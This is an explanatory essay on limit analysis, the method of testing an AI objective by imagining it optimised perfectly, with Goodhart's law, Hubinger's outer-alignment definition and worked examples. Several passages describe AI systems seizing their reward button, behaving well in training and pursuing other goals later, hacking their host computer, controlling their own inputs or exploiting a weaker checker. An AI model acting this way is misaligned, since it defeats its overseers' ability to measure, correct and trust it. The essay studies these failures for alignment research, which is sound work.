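# Limit analysis: testing an AI objective by imagining it perfectly optimised

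## What the test asks and why unlimited data matters

Limit analysis is a thought experiment for checking an objective before anyone builds or releases a system that pursues it. An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise, such as a reward, a loss or a business metric. The analyst imagines a system with unlimited data and unlimited power to search for better scores, works out which behaviour would score best, and compares that behaviour with what the designers wanted. If the two differ badly, the objective is at fault, and better training will not fix it.

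The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise utility or welfare. He calls the AI version the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. That works for a board game, where the rules define winning. In the real world, Russell thinks, people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly, so they use a stand-in. What they actually want is the intended goal, and an objective that tracks it only imperfectly is a proxy.

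### King Midas and the purpose put into the machine

The usual illustration is the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. His food, drink and family turned to gold too, and in the version that AI and Faith retells in a review of a book by Russell, he died in misery and starvation. Midas asked only for gold by touch, but he presumably wanted to be rich and alive. A trial on a chair and a few cups would not have revealed the problem, because the wish fails only when it applies to everything.

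Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, made the same point about machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they must be certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed to maximise productivity, and the owner may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but leads to the nation's destruction.

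Wiener's own fables were the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Russell later put Midas beside Wiener's sentence on a slide about "Value misalignment", and he now speaks of the "King Midas problem". *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* (Koch) reports that Russell regrets missing the problem in his 1994 textbook. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes his suggestion that a better robot would have asked the king whether "everything" included his food, drink and relatives, a question that applies limit analysis on a small scale.

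Wiener's warning applies to machines we cannot effectively interfere with once they have started. An owner who counted his stock every Friday would lose a week's bottles to a bad objective, then fix it. The case for analysing an objective in advance is strongest where correction comes late or not at all.

Russell has also turned the warning into a design requirement. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he looked for a mathematically defined problem whose solution people would welcome no matter how well the machine solved it. He added that language models fit this picture badly, because developers train them to imitate human behaviour rather than to optimise a fixed objective. This describes only part of current practice, since developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, where the objective is a score. Still, the analyst needs an objective to analyse, and a system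 may have been trained on several.

### The procedure

Wiener's bottle factory is small enough to take through all four steps.

1. State the objective exactly. "Productivity" is too vague. Suppose the program maximises the number of bottles made, with no term for sales, storage or money and no date on which to stop.
2. List everything the system can affect, including what the designers never meant it to touch. Here that means the speed of the line, the stock in the warehouse and, through spending on materials, the owner's bank balance.
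3. Find what scores highest. The behaviour with the best possible score, or the set of behaviours if several tie, is the optimum. For the factory, it is to run every line flat out for as long as there is money for glass.
4. Compare the optimum with the intended goal. The owner wanted a profit, and the optimum bankrupts him.

Designers are probably most likely to make a mistake when listing what the system can affect. Russell's example, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is software that chooses posts for a social media platform, with clickthrough as its objective. The posts can change users' habits, so the software can score highly by making people's clicks more predictable, as well as by showing them what they already like. A designer who assumes that users' tastes are fixed will miss the first possibility. Russell holds that real platforms do make people more predictable.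 From the objective alone, we can conclude only that doing so would raise the score, and we need evidence from the platforms to know whether it happens.

An analyst can often show that the optimum is unacceptable without computing it, which nobody can do for any rich objective. If some unacceptable behaviour outscores every acceptable one, the optimum must be unacceptable too, because it scores at least as high as that behaviour. In most arguments of this type, somebody describes one bad high-scoring behaviour and challenges the designers to name a good one that beats it.

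Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have used the method under several names. johnswentworth (2020) discusses it in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, and Abram Demski replies there that he thinks of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Methodology of Unbounded Analysis* as the standard reference. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that one way to check whether a design is robust to scaling up, meaning that it keeps behaving well as it gets better at optimising, is to think about what would happen if the system actually maximised its function.

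The companion idea of robustness to scaling down exposes a weakness in limit analysis. A system might be safe if it learned human values very precisely, but become steadily less safe as its approximation got worse. Limit analysis would pass this design because it assumes perfection, and so it would miss failures that imperfect learning causes in a real system.

### What unlimited data removes

The test assumes unlimited resources, though this is unrealistic, because a trained system can go wrong for several reasons at once, and unlimited resources rule out all of them except a flaw in the objective.

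Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the standard accounting for a system that learns to predict from examples. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a prediction function f, that is, its average penalty over all the cases it could meet. Four functions matter:

- f₀ has the lowest expected loss of any function whatever.
- f₁ has the lowest expected loss within the family that the designers chose, say all linear functions of the inputs.
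- f₂ is the member of that family with the lowest average loss on the n training examples.
- f₃ is what the training run actually returns, having stopped somewhat short of f₂.

The excess loss of the finished system then splits into three parts, each averaged over the random draw of training examples:

L(f₃) − L(f₀) = [L(f₁) − L(f₀)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)]

The brackets are, in order, approximation error (the family is too narrow), estimation error (the sample is too small) and optimisation error (the search stopped too early). A wider family lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. More examples lower estimation error and a more exact search lowers optimisation error, but both take computing time, which is limited in practice. For linear functions with d parameters, the simplest of Bottou and Bousquet's bounds on estimation error is proportional to √(d/n), so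 a hundred times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth.

With unlimited data and computing time, the three bracketed terms no longer trade off against one another. If the family grows until it can match f₀, the number of examples grows faster still, and the search runs to completion, all three terms shrink to zero and the system becomes f₀.

Nothing in this sum mentions the intended goal. Bottou and Bousquet take the loss as given and measure every error against the best function for that loss, so a wrong loss lies outside their accounts altogether. To bring it in, let V(f) be how well a function serves the intended goal, and let g be the function that serves it best. The shortfall of the finished system is

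V(g) − V(f₃) = [V(g) − V(f₀)] + [V(f₀) − V(f₃)]

The left-hand bracket is specification error, the gap between the objective and the intended goal. It contains no training set, no model family and no search, so no spending on any of these can reduce it. The right-hand bracket does shrink to zero as training improves, provided that only behaviour close to f₀ scores close to the best and that small changes in behaviour make small changes to V. (If very different functions tie for the lowest loss, the limit is ambiguous, and the verdict depends on how the analyst defines it.)

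Assuming unlimited data therefore isolates specification error. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, more data or a larger model will sometimes help. But neither will fix the problem if the bad advice is also what would score highest on the chatbot's objective.

The right-hand bracket in the last equation can be negative. A half-trained system may serve the intended goal better than the optimum does, because it has not yet found the behaviour that scores well on the objective but fails the goal. A large specification error at the optimum therefore shows where further improvement on the objective leads, but it does not show that the current system is doing harm.

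### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from the goal

Researchers study specification error under the name of Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal G and its proxy M, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

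Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, candidates who score 4 on the proxy average 2 on the goal. That is lower than their proxy score, but still higher than the 1.5 averaged by candidates who score 3.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated until someone changes the proxy directly. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't cause rain. Similarly, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure of learning without students learning more.

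Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with their own goals, who exploit the proxy once they know it is being used. In the classic story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Limit analysis is best suited to extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases that strong optimisation reaches. Height usually helps basketball players, for example, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

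Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to it. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the designers have learned too simple a version of it. For example, they might fit a straight line because the curved terms are tiny in the region they observed. Selection then pushes the system towards the region where those terms are large. Better modelling could in principle prevent this.

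The other route is a change of regime, where the relationship between M and G differs from one region to another. In the paper's formula, G = M + x when M is at most some threshold a, and G = M + y above it. The designers may have learned the rule below the threshold perfectly and still know nothing about y. One of the paper's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so measured speed stops tracking storm damage where the damage is worst. Another is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

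Extremal Goodhart is awkward in practice because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation and can then fail abruptly as optimisation gets stronger. They also think the four Goodhart effects tend to appear in order as optimisation pressure (how hard a system searches for higher scores) increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A team that has only dealt with noise in its metric has handled the regressional effect, which is the easiest of the four.

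A quantiliser makes the value of restraint measurable. Suppose designers trust that the proxy's average error across some distribution of ordinary actions is below c. A quantiliser ranks those actions by their proxy scores and picks at random from the top fraction f. The proxy's expected overestimate of the chosen action's value is then at most c/f, which is ten times c for the top 10 per cent and a hundred times c for the top 1 per cent. As f approaches zero, the random pick approaches the highest-scoring action, which is the case limit analysis examines, and the bound grows until it guarantees nothing.

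One critic of the fourfold scheme, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, finds "adversarial" too broad to be very useful and doubts that the regressional effect was part of the original law. The second objection seems fair for present purposes, because ordinary noise makes the best-scoring option less good than it looks, whereas the extremal effect can make it worse than doing nothing. The causal and adversarial effects matter here too, but analysts catch them only if they have listed the grade book and the cobra breeders among the things that can respond to the objective.

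### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs a news feed with one adjustable setting, provocation, which ranges from x = 0 (placid) to x = 10 (as inflammatory as the company can make it). The objective is minutes watched per day, which equals 30 + 4x. The intended goal is benefit to the user, which equals 10 + 3x − 0.5x² in some suitable unit. The company records minutes but not benefit.

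| Provocation x | Minutes watched | User benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 38 | 14 |
| 3 | 42 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 54 | 10 |
| 10 | 70 | −10 |

So far the company has tried only settings from 0 to 2. Over that range, minutes rise from 30 to 38 and benefit rises from 10 to 14. With users spread evenly across the range, the correlation between the two is 0.99, so the data would support a manager who called minutes an excellent proxy. At higher settings, benefit peaks at x = 3, returns to 10 at x = 6, and falls to −10 at x = 10, where minutes are highest. Across the whole dial, the correlation is −0.84.

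More data from the same range reduces estimation error but leaves specification error unchanged. Suppose individual users scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. With 100 users, the company can estimate the effect of one point of provocation with a standard error of about 3.5 minutes. The true effect is 4 minutes, so the company can hardly tell whether the dial does anything. With a million users, the standard error falls a hundredfold to 0.035 minutes, and the company knows the effect almost exactly. If anything, the extra data makes matters worse, because the company now has a solid reason to turn the dial up.

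Surveying users and recording benefit as well would help the company, but only partly. One problem is model insufficiency. A straight line fitted to the benefit figures between x = 0 and x = 2 predicts a benefit of about 30 at x = 10, where the true value is −10. An analyst who fitted a curve to precise enough data would notice the bend and could place the peak near 3, but only by assuming that the same formula holds beyond 2. If users start to behave differently at x = 5, because the feed has begun to make them lose friends, no amount of data from below 2 will show it. The "unlimited data" of limit analysis therefore has to include data from wherever the optimum lies, and a company's logs cover only the values of x it has already tried.

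Limit analysis finds the flaw another way. Minutes rise with x across the whole dial, so the optimum is x = 10, and the analyst asks whether anyone wants the most inflammatory feed the company can produce. She can answer without the figure of −10, but she has to recognise a bad outcome when it is described to her. A colleague who regards an inflammatory feed as healthy public debate would run the same test and report no problem.

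The verdict also depends on how far the dial turns. From 0 to 3, every rise in minutes is good for users, but further increases harm them. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent efforts to formalise the distinction between proxies that are useful to optimise and proxies that are harmful to optimise. Suppose that the company's editors refuse to publish anything above x = 4. The optimum within reach is then x = 4, with 46 minutes watched and a benefit of 14, which is better for users than the placid feed they began with. An analyst who took the dial to 10 anyway would predict a disaster that this company's feed cannot produce. Her false alarm would come from a wrong assumption about what the system can do, even though her arithmetic was correct.

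## How the limit has been defined, and why the definition changes the verdict

The verdict on the news feed depended on whether the analyst stopped the dial at 4 or turned it to 10. Most objectives have no dial, so she has to decide what "unlimited" means. Researchers have defined the limit differently, partly because they wanted to use it for different purposes.

### Solving a problem on an impossible computer

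"Unbounded analysis" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for working out what a program would do on a computer too large to exist. His main example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. The tree is finite, because the game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could search it. Shannon's description still settled what a chess program has to do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, and its builders needed several new ideas to do it.

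Edgar Allan Poe had considered the same problem without that idea. In 1836 he correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a man hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the last. Poe had not thought of searching through possible moves, so a faster machine would not have helped him. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power don't yet understand it.

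The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, does for agents in general what Shannon's search did for chess. As Yudkowsky (2015) explains, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start. In the standard form, a hypothesis written as a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times its weight. AIXI updates the weights as observations come in, then takes the action with the highest expected reward up to some fixed horizon. AIXI can be written as one equation, but nobody could ever run it.

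With AIXI, people could for the first time point to misalignment in a fully specified agent, without guessing at its motives or training history. AIXI maximises its reward signal, whatever causes that signal. If the designers reward good work by pressing a button, seizing the button scores better than working. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe this as a general problem and call it wireheading: agents that learn from rewards have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor.

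An idealisation can also hide a problem. AIXI's equation places the agent outside the world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs, so an analyst can't use it to study an agent that damages or rewrites its own hardware. Yudkowsky warns that an unbounded model may leave out the difficulty it was meant to expose. Adding a term for "the effects of any changes to the agent itself" doesn't help if nobody knows how to calculate it.

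### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky also turns the limit into a rule for designers, which he calls the Omni Test. Suppose the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If running its code would then lead to disaster, the designers should treat that as a bug, even if they never expect the system to have such power. He compares this to NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. The engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because the crash shows that the code mishandles some more general case.

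By this rule, a feed that maximises minutes watched is faulty even if editors refuse to publish anything above 4. Yudkowsky would count the editors as a secondary line of defence, like a metal cage that blocks a computer's radio signals. But a design can pass if it pauses whenever it detects that it has gained abilities nobody has vetted, or if it takes only kinds of action that its users have approved. The Omni Test therefore applies to the whole program, including its rules for stopping, so a program that contains a bad objective can still pass.

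The NASA comparison makes the test look slightly better than it is. Planets do eventually line up, but no system will ever become omnipotent. The rocket's bug is also presumably easy to fix, whereas making a system safe under unlimited power might remove most of its usefulness. Yudkowsky answers that safety shouldn't rest on guesses about what an advanced system cannot learn or do. That is persuasive for a system whose limits nobody knows, but much less so for a feed whose editors read every post before it goes out. In effect, using the Omni Test means accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers.

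### Using the limit to find the hard parts

johnswentworth uses unlimited resources to decide what to work on. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles can plan the route without thinking about petrol, because there are petrol stations everywhere. The driver of an electric car has to plan around the chargers. In AI, he argues, computing power and data are growing so fast that researchers should treat them like petrol, and treat accurate prediction the same way. The hard problems are those that would remain with any amount of all three. He adds that data scientists rarely meet a client who needs only predictive power and already has the right data. Most of the work is in turning what the client wants into a prediction problem.

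John Maxwell objected, in a comment, that some failures appear only in the limit. His example was the "malign universal prior". A predictor that weighs every possible program, as AIXI does, will give some weight to programs that contain simulated agents. Those agents might predict correctly for a long time, then skew an important prediction for their own purposes. Nobody is going to run such a predictor, so it is unclear how much the failure should worry anyone.

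johnswentworth replied that removing a constraint can never make a problem harder, because every solution to the original problem is still available. If one infinite algorithm fails, the designers can use another. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only when nobody knows any way to solve it, even with unlimited resources.

So a bad optimum shows that the objective is bad, but the task may still be easy. His reply also doesn't carry over neatly to objectives, because he gives the extra resources to the designers, who may leave them unused, while limit analysis gives them to the optimiser, which uses all of them. A feed that is harmless because it is weak is still a good solution to his relaxed problem, but an analyst who takes "minutes watched" to its optimum cannot count that weakness in its favour.

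Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks for designs that keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when their level of ability changes. Besides scaling up and scaling down, discussed earlier, he considers relative scale. Suppose one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for flaws. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. An analyst who imagines both parts with unlimited power will miss this problem, because the checker she imagines catches every flaw. The difference in capability may never arise if designers train both parts in the same way, but she can't learn from the limit whether it will.

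Garrabrant does not insist that every design pass. He thinks people may have to depend on systems that are not very robust and take care not to push them too far. *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought*, a 2022 follow-up, acknowledges seeing the value of the other two kinds of robustness long before seeing the value of robustness to scaling down.

### Hubinger's definition

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wanted a test for loss functions in particular. He and his co-authors had earlier defined outer alignment as matching the loss function to the intended goal, but he came to find this vague. If the goal is to maximise some quantity X, must the loss be a linear function of X? Almost nothing would pass. In 2020 he proposed looking only at the models with the lowest possible loss. Let M be a model, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, and let L(M) be its loss.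 Then:

ℓ* = min L(M), over all models M

L is outer aligned at optimum if every M* with L(M*) = ℓ* is trying to do what we want.

Because of the word "every", a loss fails if even one of the models that tie for best is bad. The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes. One critic asked why it was included, since a literally optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger replied that a perfect imitation of people would still make people's mistakes, and he wanted to be able to call it aligned.

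No training run reaches the lowest possible loss on a complex task, so the definition needs some defence. Hubinger points out that loss functions stay in use longer than the systems trained on them. Researchers have replaced the simple networks that once classified images, but they still train classifiers, and the newer ones score better on the same kind of loss. It therefore makes sense to ask how a model would behave if it minimised a loss perfectly.

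His other argument draws on the four Goodhart effects. He says that a loss aligned at optimum almost entirely rules out the causal and extremal effects, because the relationship between the loss and the goal holds at the extreme. The regressional and adversarial effects will not appear at the optimum either, but they can still do damage before the model reaches it. A model may learn a goal that merely correlates with the right one (a regressional failure), or it may behave well in training so that its developers keep it, then pursue something else later (an adversarial failure).

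The claim about causal and extremal effects is too generous for any system short of the optimum, because a system can get worse on the way to a good optimum. For example, a medical chatbot might have a loss of 3 for a vague answer, 1 for a confident wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. At the optimum, it always answers correctly. But a chatbot that moves from vague answers to confident wrong ones cuts its loss by two thirds while giving patients worse advice.

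Hubinger (2020) restated the definition that November in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would not lead to actions that people judge bad. Maximising paperclips is not outer aligned, because infinite data would not make it a better goal.

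A footnote in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* defines the limit. In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, the model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, it must follow the best policy for the environment it actually experiences. A reviewer of the post still found the definitions confusing and wanted them worked out mathematically in at least one toy model. For example, she found it hard to say which of the post's conditions a well-meaning AI researcher violates by unwittingly building a dangerous system.

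### Which inputs count

A loss function has no defined optimum until the inputs it covers are specified, so two people can agree about everything a model does and still reach opposite verdicts on its objective. In a dispute with Hubinger, johnswentworth took the average loss over the training data. Under that definition, a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards can be optimal, so the objective fails. Hubinger counts every input the model will meet, including those after release. The same model is then not optimal, because it behaves badly on some of those inputs. The objective may therefore pass, and the bad behaviour is attributed to the training.

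Each reading has an awkward consequence. Critics complained that under johnswentworth's reading, nearly every failure after release counts against the objective, because nobody can simulate all the dangers of the real world in training. But judging an objective only on its training data can pass one that should fail. Suppose a reward function gives a robot 100 points for walking into lava, and the training maps contain no lava. The reward function looks fine on those maps, and its flaw shows up only if the test also includes the inputs the robot meets after release.

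Even assuming infinite data does not fully define the limit, because an infinite dataset can be a quarter training data or 98 per cent training data. If the optimum depends on averages, those mixtures can have different optima.

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* shows that how hard it is to define perfect performance depends on where the right answers come from. In chess, a program can check who won, so optimal performance is unambiguous. For a camera that films a street, the right prediction is whatever the camera records next. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, the analyst can ask what the labeller would have said about a new photograph. But a language model such as GPT-3 learned from internet text, and users send it prompts that nobody on the internet ever wrote, so the analyst has to imagine a much larger internet to define a perfect continuation.

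The post's author considers several ways to do this. One is to use the universal prior, but then almost every objective would fail because of the simulated agents described above. Another is to generalise as people would, but that gives little guidance once a system far exceeds human ability. The author leans towards imagining the different internets that quantum chance could have produced since some past date, and admits that this is contrived.

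The choice of definition has already reversed one published verdict. In a survey of safety proposals, Hubinger judged that an AI trained purely to answer science and engineering questions would probably be misaligned at optimum, because he equated optimal prediction with reasoning from the universal prior. The post judges the same proposal aligned, because a model that answers every question correctly cannot work against anyone without making an answer wrong. The malign programs in the universal prior remain a danger, but as a flaw in how a real system learns, which seems the better way to classify the problem.

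#### Memorising the answers

A model receives only a finite number of inputs, so a lookup table with the right answer to each would have optimal loss. Critics raised this as a problem with Hubinger, since a table isn't trying to do anything. If tables can never count as aligned, no objective can pass the limit test. Hubinger answered that he needs optimal answers only on the inputs the model is actually given, because "every input it could encounter" is a stronger condition and harder to define.

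A table that covered every question people would ever ask it would do no harm through its answers. But an analyst working before release doesn't know what people will ask. She probably does better to consider any input that users could plausibly send, even though "plausibly" is vague.

#### Every input or the average

Hubinger argued that the proportions of different examples in the data don't matter in supervised learning, because a perfect model is right about every example, however rare. johnswentworth replied with the example of MRI scans. In a real dataset, no two scans are identical, so a model can fit every label. In infinite data, identical scans would recur, and some of those patients would have cancer while others didn't, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine the diagnosis. The model can't be right about all of them, so its answer has to depend on how often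 each outcome occurs.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 per cent of patients with a certain scan result have cancer at a specialist clinic, but only 5 per cent do in a general screening programme. If the loss counts errors, the best answer for that result is "cancer" at the clinic and "no cancer" in screening. A model trained on unlimited data from the clinic would answer "cancer" in both places, and would be wrong about 95 per cent of the screening patients with that result.

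Hubinger said he wanted a definition that removes such problems, so that it tests only the objective. johnswentworth answered that a definition should separate the problems, and that Hubinger's works only where they never arise. That objection seems right for most practical tasks, where the inputs leave some doubt about the answer. In reinforcement learning, Hubinger agrees that averages are unavoidable and uses the environment after release. He also concedes that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept when it isn't.

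### What counts as an output

A commenter called Ofer argued that no loss based only on outputs can satisfy Hubinger's definition. Even a classifier runs on a computer that draws power, uses memory and may have a network connection, so it can affect more than its outputs. For any optimal model M, there could be another model, M′, that gives exactly the same outputs but first hacks the operating system. M′ has the same loss as M, so it is also optimal, but it is not aligned. Ofer later allowed that a loss might satisfy the definition if it depended on something besides the output, such as a penalty on the model's internal structure.

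In a reply headed *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger said he would count every channel through which a model can affect anything as part of its output. He also treats the ways of hacking a loss function as part of its specification. M and M′ are then different functions, so a loss can differ between them, but an ordinary count of wrong labels is still the same for both.

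Counting every channel also creates a worse candidate. If the model can affect the world, the surest way to reach zero loss is to take control of its inputs and give itself questions with known answers. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* would block this by leaving side channels out of the definition and by requiring the right answer to each question instead of the lowest total loss over the system's lifetime.

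An example shows how the two requirements differ. Suppose a wrong label adds one point of loss now but prompts the trainers to send ten easy questions, each of which reduces the lifetime total by half a point. The wrong label lowers that total by four points overall, so a system that minimises the total gives it, while one that minimises the loss on each question does not. The author expects ordinary supervised training to push models away from such a label, but expects a robot trained by reinforcement learning to learn to influence its future tasks. Another researcher warned that an outer loop, in which developers try different training settings and keep the best, could bring the incentive back even in supervised learning.

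How much the objective should spell out may depend on the system. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* considers a question-answering AI that could score better by kidnapping its users. If the system is generally intelligent, a reward function that doesn't forbid this is incomplete. If the system is narrow, it seems odd to have to mention kidnapping, and people expect training to keep the system to its task. The post recommends deciding in advance what the reward function should handle and what the training process should handle.

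For a real classifier, the practical course is to analyse only models that can act solely through their labels, and to record this restriction as an assumption. Engineers then have to check separately that the computer confines the model in this way. Hubinger says that the class of all functions, which he used to keep the definition general, is obviously too large.

### Several optima, or none

Ties can arise without any hacking. Suppose a bank's customers all read the same model's forecasts. If it predicts a run on the bank, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts a quiet week, they leave their money there and the week is quiet. Both predictions come true, so both have zero loss. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* recommends checking every combination of optimal predictions, as Hubinger's "every" requires. The forecaster fails that test because one of its optimal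 predictions causes a bank run, but it would pass a test that required only one good optimum.

The "every" rule is safer when nobody knows which of the tied models training will produce. The weaker rule still helps designers decide what to change. If no optimal model is acceptable, they have to change the objective, but if some are, better data or a different training method might be enough.

An objective with no best score causes the opposite trouble. Hubinger's condition applies to every model that reaches the minimum, so if no model reaches it, the condition holds automatically. Ofer also noted this exception, which is quite common. Many classifiers report a probability p for the correct label and have a loss of −ln p, which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The usual networks can bring p arbitrarily close to 1 but never exactly to 1, so their loss never reaches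 zero, and Hubinger's condition holds no matter how the models behave.

We can fix the definition by considering models that are nearly optimal. Let ℓ be the greatest lower bound of the loss, which is zero here, and consider all models with a loss below ℓ + ε. The objective passes if the unacceptable models drop out as ε shrinks.

Rewards that go on for ever need a different fix. A policy that earns 1 point a day and a policy that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so they tie. If each day's points count for 90 per cent as much as the previous day's, the totals become 10 and 20. By choosing that percentage, the designers decide how much the future matters, and the verdict may depend on their choice.

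### One classifier, six verdicts

The table uses an invented example, a phone app that labels wild mushrooms edible or poisonous from photographs. Its loss is the share of photographs it gets wrong, and the intended goal is that nobody eats a poisonous mushroom. Each row makes a different assumption about the limit.

| What the analyst assumes | What scores best | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs users will send; each one settles the species; the label is the only output | Labelling every photograph correctly | Pass |
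| Training photographs only, with no death caps among them | Several models tie, and some of them call death caps edible | Fail |
| All users' photographs, but some edible and deadly mushrooms look identical | Calling the whole group edible, if most of them are | Fail |
| Every channel counts, and the loss is the total number of errors over the app's lifetime | Controlling which photographs arrive | Fail |
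| As in the top row, but models may also attack the phone | An honest model and its attacking twin tie | Fail if every optimum must be good, pass if one is enough |
| The loss is −ln p, and the networks can never reach p = 1 | Nothing | Pass, automatically |

The app's error count is the same in every row except the last. Its makers should worry most about the failure with identical photographs. If 95 in 100 such mushrooms are edible, the app makes the fewest errors by calling them all edible, however much data it has, and 5 in 100 users who trust it may be poisoned. A loss that gave 100 penalty points for missing a poisonous mushroom and 1 for a needless warning would change the app's best answer to "poisonous", because the penalty for every 100 photographs would total 95 points, compared with 500 for "edible".

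The missing death caps are a problem with the photographs, so the analyst should add more of them rather than rewrite the loss. The takeover of the photo supply is a false alarm because the app can only print a label. The automatic pass is worthless because the app would still pass if somebody swapped the labels throughout the training data and it learned to recommend poisonous mushrooms.

The researchers' dispute also included a classifier that swaps the labels for cats and dogs. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* calls such a classifier aligned, only less useful. The swap is harmless enough with pets, but a similar one with mushrooms would kill people. Whether an optimum is acceptable therefore depends on what users do with the answer, which the loss does not include.

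### What to fix before giving a verdict

1. The exact loss or reward, who or what supplies the right answers, and whether the score applies to each input, an average or a lifetime total.
2. The inputs that count, in what proportions, and whether they include everything users could plausibly send after release.
3. How the system handles inputs that don't settle the answer.
4. The models under consideration, and every channel through which they can act.
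5. Whether all the tied optima must be acceptable or only one, and what to examine if no model reaches the best score.
6. What would count as an unacceptable outcome, given how people will use the system.

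## Case analyses: what the test found in proposed objectives

Critics have applied limit analysis to real proposals since at least 2003. In the best-documented case, the designer kept answering critics and revising his proposal for more than ten years, so we can see what he learned from the test and where he thought it was unfair.

### Hibbard's smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into more intelligent machines as their source of reward.

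Yudkowsky objected two years later that drugging people or making quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy this objective. The system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent mind predicts long-term effects with a model of the world. That model would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

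By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's AI would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that people who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would not mistake a smiley for a person. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a drawing from a face.

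In his reply, Yudkowsky (2006) said people tend to judge how stupid something is by how far it is from what they want. The AI doesn't reject the recogniser's code if the result looks silly, because that code determines which results count as good. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has the chance to label one "not a smile".

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* adds a counting argument. For example, a black-and-white picture of two pixels by two has 16 possible versions, which can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 2^16, or 65,536, ways. Labelling ten of the pictures leaves 64 ways that fit the labels. For a picture of 256 pixels by 256, the number of ways is 2^(2^65536), and any realistic set of labels leaves a vast number that fit. Which one the machine picks depends on how it generalises, which may not match what the designer had in mind.

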